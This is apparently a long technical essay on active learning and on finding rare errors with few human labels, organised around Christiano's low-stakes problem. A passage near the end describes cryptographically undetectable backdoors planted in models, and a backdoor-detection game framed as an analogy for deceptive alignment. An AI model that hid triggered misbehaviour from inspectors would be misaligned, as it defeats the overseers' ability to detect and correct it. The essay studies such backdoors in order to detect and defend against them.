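An opaque predictor reports only the average of its models' predictions, so a probability of 0.001 for yes can arise in two ways. One model in 1,000 may give yes a probability of 1 while the others give it 0, or every model may predict that the human says yes once in 1,000 times. A label helps to choose between the models only in the first case.

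If the noise in the example falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the predictor gives yes the same probability on all 100,000 questions. On the first day, a learner that uses only these probabilities has a 1 in 100 chance of picking an exception question and a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking question 700.

After the human answers no to one exception question, the predictor's probability of yes rises from 1/1000 to 1/999 on each of the other exception questions, but stays at exactly 1/1000 on the noisy ones. A learner that could detect such small changes would soon identify the exception questions. But this works only because the predictions on the noisy questions in the example never change. In a large neural network, a single training step slightly changes almost every prediction, so a shift of one part in a million would be lost among the others.

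Christiano's assumptions limit the predictor's total loss but leave open how it arrives at its answers. The predictor need not be an average of models, so a learner cannot count on such shifts.

### Asking the predictor where it will be wrong

Christiano considers a learner that has the predictor generate a question it will answer poorly, and then puts that question to the human. If the predictor does answer poorly, it learns a lot from the label. If it answers well but would have failed on another question, it mispredicted its own failures. Christiano argues that the label still brings some progress in that case, though perhaps exponentially less.

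In the example, labeling question 700 would give the predictor a loss of 9.97 bits and identify the right model at once. Labeling any other exception question would give it a loss of 0.0014 bits and eliminate only one model.

"Poorly" should be measured by how much worse the predictor does than the reference predictor, which here is model 700. If it meant "with a high loss", the predictor should name a noisy question, because the human's answer is ten times as likely to differ from its prediction there as on question 700.

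| Expected log loss in bits | Question 700 | Other exception question | Noisy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own estimate | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| Predictor's actual loss | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.081 |
| Reference predictor's loss | 0 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Gap to the reference predictor | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0 |

A learner with access to the bottom row would query question 700 on the first day. But computing that row requires the reference predictor, and anyone who had that predictor would use it to answer the questions.

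A learner might instead train another model to forecast the predictor's loss. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that improving on the predictor's own estimate this way is at least as hard as finding a group of inputs on which the predictor is miscalibrated, but not much harder. A predictor is miscalibrated on a group when its probabilities do not match the actual frequencies in that group.

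In the example, the predictor is perfectly calibrated on the exception questions as a whole. It gives yes a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the human says yes to one of the 1,000, question 700. Its average loss on them is 0.011 bits, which matches its estimate. The predictor is badly miscalibrated only on groups that contain question 700 and few or no other questions, and without outside information the learner needs that question's label to find such a group. Gollakota and colleagues note that a loss model can do better if it has information the original predictor lacked, such as a patient's medical history alongside an X-ray.

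DEUP, the method of Lahlou and colleagues, comes closer to measuring Christiano's gap. It trains an error model on the mistakes that the main model makes on new examples, then subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise from the predicted error. The result estimates how far the main model falls short of the best possible predictor. On the noisy questions, the result is correctly zero. For question 700, the error model can learn only from the labels of other questions. If these include other exception questions, where the loss was 0.0014 bits, it will probably forecast a similar loss for question 700.

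When researchers can't estimate the noise, Lahlou and colleagues suggest leaving the subtraction out, mainly if there is no reason to think the noise varies much between inputs. Here it varies a great deal, so without the subtraction the noisy questions come first again.

### Christiano's list of proxies

In Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano discusses a system that invents difficult training cases. The system should look for cases that are realistic and that the model could learn to handle, not ones that are merely hard. He lists several signs that might identify such cases, but none of them picks out question 700 without using too many resources.

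- The user could judge whether the model ought to do better. On question 700 the user would notice the wrong answer immediately, but only after looking at it. There are 100,000 answers a day and time to check one.
- The learner could train the model on similar examples and see whether it improves quickly. A label on another exception question raises the probability of the right answer to question 700 from 1/1000 to 1/999. Even after 500 such labels it is only 1/500.
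- Gradients measure how strongly a label would change the model. For a standard yes-or-no output with probability p, the expected size of the gradient at that output is 2p(1 − p), if the model's own probabilities are used to weigh the two answers. This gives 0.002 on question 700 and 0.02 on a noisy question.
- Explicit uncertainty is the entropy that uncertainty sampling uses, with the same result.
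- The behaviour of similar models amounts to a committee, which helps only if the right model, or a steady supply of new ones, gets into it.

Christiano adds that the user only needs to say which of two mistakes is more serious or easier to fix, rather than score each on an absolute scale. That makes each judgement easier, but someone still has to select the two mistakes.

### Random queries as insurance

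A learner can protect itself against the worst of these failures by tossing a coin each day. On heads it labels a random question, and on tails it follows its usual rule. A bad day then contributes at least 1/(2N) bits of excess loss on average, instead of 1/N, so the bound on random labelling doubles:

B/(2N) ≤ R, which gives B ≤ 2·N·R = 2,000,000.

As before, this assumes the predictor does no better than the reference predictor elsewhere. This assumption must now hold for the questions the rule selects as well as the random ones.

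In the example, uncertainty sampling never reaches question 700 without the coin toss, and with it takes about 200,000 days on average, or nearly 550 years. Adding the coin toss does little harm to a good rule. The learner that sees all the models needs at most 999 queries in the disagreement region, so if it spends half its days on random questions, it has at most about 2,000 bad days on average. Labeling at random on only one day in ten does less harm to a good rule, but raises the bound to 10·N·R.

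The mixture therefore prevents a bad rule from being much worse than random labelling. It does nothing to remove the dependence on N.

### Two answers to the same question

Another response is to ask the predictor about two independent human answers to the same question. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans that receive this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these situations, but two doctors labeling each scan would disagree half the time on the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones.

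In the version of the example with 0.1 percent noise, the predictor gives a single yes the same probability on every question. Its probabilities for two yeses differ by a factor of 1,000:

- On question 700, one yes leaves only model 700 standing, so a second yes is certain. The joint probability is 1/1000 × 1 = 1/1000.
- On a noisy question, the first yes says nothing about the second. The joint probability is 1/1000 × 1/1000 = 1/1,000,000.

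Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. They train a model to predict two answers to each question and let it see the first while it predicts the second. An expert gains nothing from seeing someone else's answer, so any improvement is a sign of ignorance. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, and p(y | y) is its probability after the model has seen the same answer once, their measure of ignorance is

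V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)).

On question 700, V = 0.001 × (1 − 0.001), or about 0.001, and on the noisy questions it is zero. For an exact average of models, V is positive whenever the models give y different probabilities. A learner could therefore reconstruct the disagreement region from pair predictions without seeing any individual model, and would again have at most 999 bad days.

Johnson and colleagues proved that V equals the average squared error of the model's probabilities if the model's pair predictions are calibrated. In their test on images that more than 50 people had labelled, their best model estimated a squared error of 0.054, against an actual error of 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053.

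*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) reports a similar effect in a small language model. The prompt contained a question and a proposed answer. If the question had a fixed answer that the model had not learned, the model raised its probability for the proposed answer, even when that answer was wrong. If the question's answer was random, the model's prediction stayed the same.

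The guarantee by Johnson and colleagues applies to averages over questions that the model cannot tell apart. They also derive a confidence score for each answer, p(y)/p(y | y), which limits how often the model gives an answer that the human would never give. For the answer no on an exception question, the score is 0.999, so at most one such answer in 1,000 should be one the human would never give. Exactly one is, the answer to question 700. The predictor can therefore meet the guarantee in full and still get question 700 wrong every time.

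V does flag the exception questions, but only if the pair predictions are accurate there. Suppose a trained pair model treats the two answers to question 700 as independent and gives two yeses a probability of one in a million, so V is zero. A pair of labels on question 700 would expose the mistake, but a V of zero gives no reason to request one. Miscalibration also occurs in practice. When Johnson and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about the digits of π, some of its confidence scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. A few were around 10,000 or higher, mostly for malformed answers unlike anything in the training data.

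Christiano's limit on total loss rules out this mistake if it applies to repeated questions. Model 700 loses nothing when the human says yes to question 700 twice, so the predictor may lose at most 10 bits on the two answers together. It must therefore give two yeses a probability of at least 2^−10, or 1/1024. However, the limit still allows false alarms on other questions.

Suppose the noise is again 1 percent, and the predictor gives model 700 a weight of 1/1024 and puts the rest on one faulty model. The faulty model answers no to question 700 and treats every noisy question as having a fixed but unknown answer, which is yes with a probability of 1 percent. This predictor stays within 10 bits of model 700 on any sequence of labels. But V for the answer yes is about 0.0099 on each noisy question and only 0.00098 on question 700. A learner that queries the largest V therefore queries all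 99,000 noisy questions before question 700, and has one bad day for each of them.

The learner can avoid this by having the human answer each question twice. On a noisy question, the two answers differ about 2 percent of the time, an outcome to which the faulty model assigns zero probability. About 50 pairs, or 100 days of labelling, produce one mismatch on average, which is enough to eliminate the faulty model. Nobody has shown that paired labels would work as well against every predictor that meets Christiano's assumptions.

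## Proofs that some errors cannot be found with few labels

Uncertainty sampling and a fixed committee both missed question 700 because of how they choose queries, but a better rule might not find it quickly either. Even a learner with access to every model may need 999 labels. Researchers have proved that many other problems are hard in the same way. They count how many hypotheses one label can eliminate, so their proofs apply to every rule for choosing queries.

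### Targets with a rare label

Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some interval of numbers and 0 outside it. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) showed that this small change to the threshold problem can remove all the benefit of choosing queries. Divide the line into 1/ε intervals, each containing a fraction ε of the inputs. Let h0 be the rule that outputs 0 everywhere. Let h1 output 1 only inside interval 1, h2 only inside interval 2, and so on.

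A query inside interval 5 tests only h5, because every other rule outputs 0 there. If one of the rules h1, h2, ... is correct and each is equally likely, a learner must query about half the intervals to have an even chance of finding it. For an error rate of one in a million, that is about half a million labels, compared with 20 for a threshold.

Linear separators, which label points by which side of a line or flat surface they fall on, have the same weakness. If the inputs lie on a circle, a straight line can cut off any short arc. Because these arcs behave like the intervals, some targets again need on the order of 1/ε labels.

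Other targets in the same class are easy. If the smaller side of the line contains a tenth of the circle, about ten random labels will turn up a point on each side. Two binary searches then find where the line crosses the circle, using about 40 more labels for one-in-a-million accuracy. Only targets with one very rare label are hard.

Dasgupta generalized the argument with a quantity called the splitting index, ρ. For every pair of hypotheses that differ on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the learner has to eliminate at least one member, which breaks up the pair. A query ρ-splits a list of such pairs if it breaks up at least a fraction ρ of them whatever the answer. For thresholds, some query always breaks up at least half. For the roughly 1/ε pairs (h0, h1), (h0, h2) and so on, an answer of 0 breaks up only one pair, so ρ is about ε. In the worst case, every learner needs about 1/ρ labels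 unless it has a very large supply of unlabelled examples.

Hypothesis classes made of computer programs contain the same pattern. For almost any program and any question, a slightly longer program gives the same answers except on that one question. Specifying one question out of 100,000 takes 17 bits, plus a fixed amount of code to make the exception. If the original program is correct, each label eliminates only one variant, as in Christiano's argument for the limit of 2^R bad days. A learner could guess correctly by choosing the original program because it is the shortest, but confirming the guess would take just as many labels.

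### The star number

Dasgupta pictured h0 at the centre of a star, with a spoke to each of the other rules, and each query as cutting off one spoke. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, turned this picture into a measure of how hard a class is for active learning. The star number is the largest s for which there are s inputs x1, ..., xs and hypotheses h0, h1, ..., hs such that, for every i,

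DIS({h0, hi}) ∩ {x1, ..., xs} = {xi}.

In other words, each hi differs from h0 on xi and agrees with h0 on the other listed inputs. It may differ from h0 on inputs outside the list. If there is no largest s, the star number is infinite.

For thresholds, s = 2. If one input lies on each side of the threshold, the threshold can move past either input without changing the other's label. With three inputs, at least two lie on the same side, and moving the threshold past the farther one also changes the nearer one's label.

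For intervals, s is infinite, because a short enough interval can contain any one input on the list and exclude the rest, however long the list is. If inputs run from 0 to 1 and every interval must be at least w wide, s is finite, and Hanneke and Yang show that it is roughly 2/w. With w = 0.1, s is between 20 and 22.

The 1,000 single-exception models have a star number of 999 because, with model 1,000 as the centre, each of the other models differs from it on a question of its own. The largest number of bad days for a learner that sees all the models is also 999.

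The bounds also depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the hypotheses can produce every combination of answers. For the realizable case, Hanneke and Yang proved that the label complexity Λ of the best possible method, in the worst case over targets and input distributions, satisfies

max(min(s, 1/ε), d, log min(1/ε, |H|)) ≲ Λ ≲ min(s, d/ε, s·d/log s) · log(1/ε),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ≲ ignores constant factors. If s is finite, the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε). If s is infinite, it grows at least as fast as 1/ε, and active learning is hardly better than random labelling. Noisy labels raise the lower bound further.

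The VC dimension alone does not reveal this difficulty. Thresholds and single-exception models both have VC dimension 1, the latter because no model answers yes to two of the exception questions. However, their star numbers are 2 and 999, respectively.

### Finding a good rule without being able to verify it

In the interval problem, a learner that guesses "0 everywhere" may be exactly right before it sees any labels. It needs 1/ε labels only to rule out the alternatives. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, by Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, separates finding a good classifier from verifying it. To find one, the learner must return a classifier whose error is at most ε. To verify it, the learner must also return a bound on the error, computed from what it has observed, that is no larger than ε and correct with high probability.

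Their method for intervals labels random inputs until one has the label 1, then runs a binary search for each end of the interval. Until it finds a 1, it predicts 0 for every input.

- If the interval covers 1 percent of inputs, about 100 random labels find it. The two binary searches bring the total to roughly 140 for one-in-a-million accuracy.
- If there is no interval, the working answer is correct from the start, but the learner cannot tell. After 1,000 random labels, all of them 0, it still has a 90 percent chance of having missed an interval that covers one input in 10,000.

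For any fixed target, the number of labels needed to find a good classifier therefore grows only with log(1/ε) once ε is small enough. Balcan and colleagues proved a weaker result for every class with a finite VC dimension, showing that for each fixed target, some active learner finds a good classifier with a number of labels that grows more slowly than 1/ε.

The improvement can be very small. The counterexample is an infinite tree in which the nodes labeled 1 form a single path down from the root, with one node at each level. The VC dimension is 1, but the nodes can have so many children that finding the next node on the path takes on the order of 1/√ε labels. Other versions of the tree bring the number of labels as close to 1/ε as desired.

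Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, completed this picture in 2024, for learners that decide in advance how many unlabelled examples to inspect. A uniform guarantee uses the same constants for every target and input distribution. A universal guarantee also covers all of them, but lets the constants differ from case to case. Under universal guarantees, every class falls into one of four groups, according to how fast the error can fall with the number of labels n:

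- arbitrarily fast, as for thresholds restricted to whole numbers
- exponentially, like e^(−n)
- faster than 1/n, but sometimes only slightly
- arbitrarily slowly, as for the class of all possible classifiers.

The second and third groups differ in whether a learner can keep encountering larger and larger stars. With intervals, this stops after a single label of 1, which reduces the problem to finding two thresholds and leaves a set of hypotheses with a star number of 4. Linear separators allow ever larger stars, because any set of points that form the corners of a convex shape is a star.

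| Class of rules | Star number | Labels needed for the worst target | Error after n labels for a fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the real line | 2 | on the order of log(1/ε) | falls like e^(−n) |
| Intervals | infinite | at least on the order of 1/ε | falls like e^(−n) |
| Linear separators in two or more dimensions | infinite | at least on the order of 1/ε | falls faster than 1/n, sometimes only slightly |

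Christiano's problem requires only finding, not verifying, because bad days count whether or not anyone notices them. But the results for fixed targets help little here. They show that any finite class can be learned with a constant number of labels, so they do not distinguish a thousand bad days from a million. The constants also depend on the target, and adversarial errors amount to assuming the worst target. Balcan and colleagues point out that the distinction between finding and verifying disappears when the bound cannot depend on the target or the input distribution.

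A safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs verification. It has to show that the error rate is low without relying on a constant that depends on where the unknown errors are. With random testing, about 3/ε labels without a single error establish with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below ε. For an error rate of one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 labels, or more than 800 years at one a day. Dasgupta's intervals show that choosing the test inputs may reduce this only by a constant factor. Finding without verification can be enough when individual mistakes do little harm and can be corrected, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting.

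### Asking for counterexamples

All these lower bounds assume that the learner picks an example and a human labels it. People can often find examples themselves, too. Someone building a hate speech filter can search the web for hateful posts, or look for ones that the current filter has let through. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) models this with a search oracle. The learner describes a set of hypotheses, and the oracle returns a labelled example that every hypothesis in the set gets wrong, or nothing if no such example exists.

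In the interval problem, the learner first submits the rule "0 everywhere". If the oracle returns an example, its label must be 1, and the learner finds the ends of the interval with two binary searches. The number of labels falls from on the order of 1/ε to on the order of log(1/ε). If the oracle returns nothing, the learner has verified that "0 everywhere" is correct, which would otherwise have taken the most labels.

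The same method handles a target made of several intervals. The learner starts with the simplest class and moves to a more complex one only when the oracle returns an example that no remaining hypothesis in the current class fits. For a target with k intervals, it makes at most k + log2(1/ε) searches, which is fewer than 23 for three intervals and a target error ε of one in a million. The number of ordinary labels still grows only polynomially in log(1/ε).

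A search oracle would also let the learner identify the correct single-exception model within about ten searches, if the learner could see the models. The learner submits half of them. If the correct one is not in that half, all 500 submitted models are wrong about question 700, and the oracle returns that question. Otherwise the oracle returns nothing, and the learner divides that half again.

This oracle is powerful because it can confirm that no counterexample exists. To confirm this for the single-exception models, a human would have to know the correct answers to all 100,000 questions. Christiano has proposed using a second AI system to raise challenges, and such a system could do the searching instead. But its finding no mistakes is reassuring only if it would have found any that existed.

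### When a pool can replace invented questions

A learner can also ask stronger questions by making up inputs instead of choosing them from a pool. This doesn't help with the single-exception models, but it can help a lot with linear separators.

*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example with m clusters of points along a curve. Each cluster has a separator that cuts off only that cluster, so labelling a real point tests only one separator. An invented point away from the curve can fall on the positive side of half the separators and the negative side of the rest. With 1,000 clusters, a learner that invents points needs at most 11 labels, and a learner restricted to the pool needs at least 500, even if the pool is unlimited.

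Sharma then asks when a pool is as good as invented points for separators whose boundary passes through the origin. For these, only a point's direction from the origin matters. Two conditions are sufficient:

- No flat boundary through the origin contains a positive fraction of the data.
- Every small range of directions, taken together with the opposite directions, contains some of the data.

If both conditions hold, the learner can wait for a real point close to the invented one or its mirror image, and query that. The number of labels it needs then grows only with log(1/ε), which is nearly as few as it would need if it could query invented points. If either condition fails, pool learners need on the order of 1/ε labels for some distributions.

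Learning with few labels can require a very large number of unlabelled examples. Sharma proved that in three or more dimensions, for any number of unlabelled examples fixed in advance, some distribution meets both conditions but still requires at least 1/(10ε) labels. The useful points are so rare that the learner will probably never see one. Dasgupta had constructed a similar case in which a second type of input, making up a tiny fraction τ of the data, reduces the number of labels needed to the order of log(1/ε), but the learner must inspect on the order of 1/τ unlabelled examples to benefit.

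*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows that active learning has limited benefit even when inputs are Gaussian and the classifier is a linear separator that need not pass through the origin. Ignoring smaller factors, choosing from a pool of m examples reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of log m compared with passive learning. Squaring the pool size therefore only doubles the possible saving, and a substantial advantage requires a pool that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A learner that can create its own inputs avoids this limit, provided a human can label them.

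### Errors that no feasible search finds

Even unlimited labels may not be enough when the number of possible inputs is extremely large. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can alter any classifier so that it gives wrong answers on certain inputs, and that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This is true even if an inspector can query both models as often as any efficient algorithm could. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain computations would take impractically long.

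The star number measures a different obstacle, the limit on how much a learner gains from each label even with unlimited computing time. The inspector in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof is limited only by computing time, because the original model effectively gives it unlimited correct labels. The two models disagree on some inputs, but no efficient method can find one, so a query rule based on disagreement would have no inputs to select.

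Christiano's original problem is easier in one respect, because the bad question is known to be on a list that a human could eventually finish labelling. An inspector with both models could run them on the whole list and see where they differ. The cryptographic result matters when there is no such list, as in the tree-structured version with its 2.5 × 10^30 questions. That result describes deliberate tampering, and does not show that ordinary training produces errors this well hidden.

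Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some training methods, even an inspector with the full network and its training data cannot efficiently distinguish an altered model from an unaltered one. Inspecting a model's internals is therefore not guaranteed to reveal errors that a small set of labels misses.

### Catching a bad input when it arrives

A defender may only need to recognise the bad input when someone submits it, rather than find it in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game.

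1. An attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

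With unlimited computing time, the best defender is right with probability 1 minus a constant times d·ε, and never less than one half, where d is again the VC dimension. Reliable defence is therefore possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To achieve this, the defender records the model's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that the sample probably contains none of the altered ones. The defender uses this sample to predict the answer to the submitted input, repeats this with new samples, and flags the input if most of the predictions contradict the model. With enough repetitions, the defender's chance of being wrong is at most about 15·d·ε. For d = 10 and ε = one in a million, this is 0.015 percent.

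Such a detector could also choose queries. Suppose the model is wrong about one of the 100,000 daily questions, so ε is 1/100,000. By the same proof, the detector would raise at most about 10·d false alarms a day on average. If d = 1, a human who checked one flagged question a day would reach the real error in about eleven days.

But the detector would not catch the error on question 700, even though the single-exception models do have d = 1. The human's answer there is yes, while the predictor's is no, as it is on every other exception question. Samples of the predictor's other answers also suggest no, so the detector would not flag this one. It can detect an exception that a model should not make, but not a missing one.

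The random trigger excludes this case. If the attacker chose f after seeing x*, it could start with a function that makes an exception at x* and move the exception somewhere else. Christiano and colleagues show that no detector could then do better than guessing, even though the function class in their example has a VC dimension of only 1.

The size of d, the VC dimension, also limits the guarantee. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so for a network with billions of weights the guarantee would apply only to errors rarer than one in billions.

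Computing time also limits the defence, because the exact version takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide the altered part.

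For some classes of models, a defender can do better by looking at how the model reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and the branch end the input reaches determines the answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a tree with 1,000 branch ends sends fewer than one input in a million to an end that is 30 or more tests deep. An attacker who wants to change the answer on very few inputs needs a deep branch in either the original or the altered tree, so the defender only has to check how deep the submitted input goes. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

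Christiano and colleagues studied this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it recognises that training is over. They regard the random trigger as the weak point of the analogy, because a deceptive model's trigger comes from its design and training data. A defence that relearns the model from its own answers is also unsatisfying, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. They expect more from methods that look for the mechanism by which the model concludes it is in training, though they have few examples. Unlike the defender in the game, a real developer would have the advantage of access to the entire training process.

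## Proved guarantees for disagreement methods on randomly drawn data

In the hard classes above, one label often rules out only one hypothesis. Many other classes are easier, and for some of them theorists have proved that querying where hypotheses disagree finds an accurate hypothesis with few labels. These proofs assume that all questions, including those the system will face later, are drawn at random from one fixed source.

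### Discarding a hypothesis after one contradiction

The algorithm of Cohn and colleagues, which theorists call CAL after the authors' initials, works through a stream of unlabelled examples.

1. Start with the whole hypothesis class as the version space.
2. Query the next example x if it lies in the disagreement region, and skip it otherwise.
3. After each answer, discard every hypothesis that it contradicts.
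4. Stop when a random input has a probability of less than ε of falling in the disagreement region, and return any survivor.

The learner can carry out step 2 without listing the surviving hypotheses. It can look for one hypothesis that fits all the labels so far plus a 0 on x, and another that fits them plus a 1. If it finds both, x is in the disagreement region. This makes CAL usable with some models that a developer can train but not inspect. However, a large neural network can usually fit either label on a new input, so a learner that used one this way would query nearly every input.

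If some hypothesis in the class is exactly right and every label is correct, the returned hypothesis has error at most ε. A single wrong label removes this guarantee, as it did for binary search. If the true threshold is 0.6 and the human mistakenly answers 1 at 0.5, CAL discards the true threshold, and later answers raise its estimate only to 0.5. The final rule mislabels 10 percent of inputs, although it fits every label the learner received.

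Such mistakes can matter even when they are rare. CAL needs about 23 queries to reach an error rate of one in 100,000 on the threshold problem. If the human gets 1 percent of labels wrong, there is a 21 percent chance that at least one of those 23 labels is wrong.

### Discarding a hypothesis only when its error is clearly higher

*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) introduced A², short for "agnostic active", the first algorithm with a guarantee that covers wrong labels of every kind. It rules out classifiers by comparing error rates instead of relying on a single contradicting label.

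1. Draw random examples from the current disagreement region and have a human label them.
2. For each surviving hypothesis, use these labels to compute a lower and an upper bound on its error rate in the region.
3. Discard a hypothesis if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound of any survivor.
4. If the disagreement region has shrunk by at least half, start a new round inside the smaller region. Otherwise, add more than twice as many labels and repeat steps 2 and 3.
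5. Stop when the remaining uncertainty about the lowest error rate, multiplied by the probability of the region, is at most ε. Return the hypothesis with the smallest upper bound.

If the same wrong answer at 0.5 is one of 100 labels spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true threshold, 0.6, has one error in 100. For illustration, let the bounds lie 10 percentage points on either side of the observed error, so the true threshold's upper bound is 11 percent. A threshold of 0.3 has 29 errors and a lower bound of 19 percent, so A² discards it. Thresholds between about 0.38 and 0.80 survive, including the true one. The wrong label shifts each error estimate by only one percentage point. The next round takes a fresh sample from the smaller region.

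The proof that A² works splits a hypothesis's error into two parts. If D is the probability that a random input falls in the disagreement region, then

error(h) = D · (error of h inside the region) + (1 − D) · (error outside it).

All the survivors give the same answers outside the region, so their errors there are equal and don't affect which is best. The learner only needs to compare their errors inside the region, and the smaller D is, the less precise that comparison needs to be. If D is 1 percent and ε is 0.1 percent, comparing error rates inside the region to within 10 percentage points is enough.

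As a result, A² can pick a nearly optimal hypothesis with fewer labels than it would take to measure that hypothesis's error rate. In the earlier example where inputs between 0.10 and 0.11 also have the label 1, A² settles near 0.6 and may never detect that it mislabels that small interval. Its guarantee limits only how much its error rate exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class, so it does not cover mistakes that all the surviving hypotheses share.

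Balcan and colleagues proved that the number of labels A² needs to learn thresholds grows roughly as log(1/ε), provided the best threshold's error rate is below ε/16. For any class, A² needs at most about twice as many labels as a standard method that learns from random examples using the same error bounds.

### The disagreement coefficient

How many labels these methods need depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the hypotheses improve. Let h* be the best hypothesis, and let B(h*, r) contain every hypothesis that differs from h* on at most a fraction r of inputs. The disagreement coefficient is

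θ = the largest value, over all r ≥ r0, of Pr[x is in DIS(B(h*, r))] / r,

where r0 is the smallest radius of interest, usually about ε. A small θ means that hypotheses close to the best one disagree only on a small set of inputs.

For thresholds under uniform inputs, B(h*, r) contains the thresholds within r of the true one. They disagree on an interval of length 2r, so θ = 2.

For intervals, θ depends on the width w of the target. When r is less than w, each end of the interval can move by up to r in either direction, so the disagreement region has length 4r. Once r exceeds w, B(h*, r) also includes tiny intervals anywhere on the line, and the region covers all inputs. θ is therefore the larger of 4 and 1/w. If the target labels every input 0, B(h*, r) includes short intervals anywhere on the line at every radius, and θ is 1/ε.

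The single-exception models also have a large coefficient. Each wrong model differs from the right one on two of the 100,000 questions, its own and question 700. B(h*, r) therefore contains all 1,000 models at r = 2/100,000, and they disagree on 1,000 questions. So θ = (1,000/100,000) / (2/100,000) = 500.

The coefficient enters CAL's label count as follows. Suppose all the survivors have an error of at most r. Halving r takes on the order of d/r random examples, where d is the VC dimension. At most a fraction θr of them fall in the disagreement region, and CAL queries only those, which comes to about θ·d labels. Getting from an error of 1 to ε takes log2(1/ε) halvings, so the total is on the order of

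θ · d · log(1/ε),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Passive learning needs on the order of d/ε. For thresholds, the formula gives about 2 × 1 × 17 = 34 labels at an accuracy of one in 100,000, close to the 23 that CAL needs on average. For "0 everywhere" in the interval class, it gives more than passive learning needs, so the bound promises no saving.

### Query by committee relies on its prior

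The guarantee for query by committee uses probabilities over hypotheses. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed the version that draws a new committee of two for each input. The learner stops when the two members have agreed on enough consecutive inputs. For an error rate of one in 100,000 and a 5 percent chance of failure, a learner that has used 100 labels needs agreement on about 1.3 million consecutive inputs before it stops.

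They proved that if the expected information from a query never falls below some fixed positive amount, error falls exponentially with the number of queries. To reach error ε, the learner then needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels and 1/ε unlabelled inputs. They showed that this holds for an important case, linear separators (perceptrons). With 1,000 single-exception models, however, the first label on an exception question carries only 0.011 bits, so the theorem guarantees only a much slower decrease in error.

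Gaining information from each query is not enough for the guarantee. Freund and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of input, each with its own unknown threshold. For either type, a query at the midpoint of the remaining range always yields a full bit, so a learner looking only for the most even split could query type 1 forever. A rule drawn from its version space would still be wrong on a third of type 2 inputs, or a sixth of all inputs, however many labels it used. Query by committee avoids this problem because it takes inputs as they arrive and its members often disagree on type 2.

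The theorem assumes that the labels are noiseless and that the true hypothesis is drawn from the learner's prior, the weights it initially gives to the hypotheses. If the labels are noisy or the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true hypothesis, the method fails in the same way as CAL, because it also discards a hypothesis as soon as a single label contradicts it.

A wrong prior can be equally damaging. Suppose the true threshold is 0.9, but the prior gives all thresholds above 0.5 a combined weight of 10^−20. Both committee members will almost certainly be below 0.5, so the learner queries only inputs below 0.5, and the answers move the members up toward that point. After the members agree on a long run of inputs, the learner returns a threshold near 0.5 and mislabels 40 percent of inputs, even though the true hypothesis was in the version space throughout. Christiano's estimate of the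 prior weight on the correct model of a human is vastly smaller than 10^−20.

Reducing weights gradually instead of discarding hypotheses helps, but recovery can be slow. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, illustrate this with three hypotheses and eight questions:

| | Starting weight | Answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 1111 1111 |
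| Hypothesis 2 | just under 0.1 | 1111 0000 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.000001 | 0000 1110 |
| Correct answers | | 0000 1111 |

Hypothesis 3 is the best, with only one mistake. But nearly all the weight is on hypotheses 1 and 2, so the learner queries the last four questions, where those two disagree. Hypothesis 1 gets all four right and hypothesis 3 gets one wrong, so hypothesis 3 loses weight relative to hypothesis 1, even though hypothesis 1 is wrong on half of all the questions. The learner never queries the first four questions, where hypotheses 1 and 2 make the same mistakes.

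Hypothesis 2 loses weight even faster, and once its weight falls below that of hypothesis 3, the learner starts to query the first four questions. This takes about 77 queries on average if each wrong answer multiplies a hypothesis's weight by e^(−1/5), or about 0.82. To guarantee steady progress in such cases, Price and Zhou's algorithm, when choosing queries, halves the influence of any tight cluster of hypotheses that holds most of the weight.

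### The price of imperfect labels

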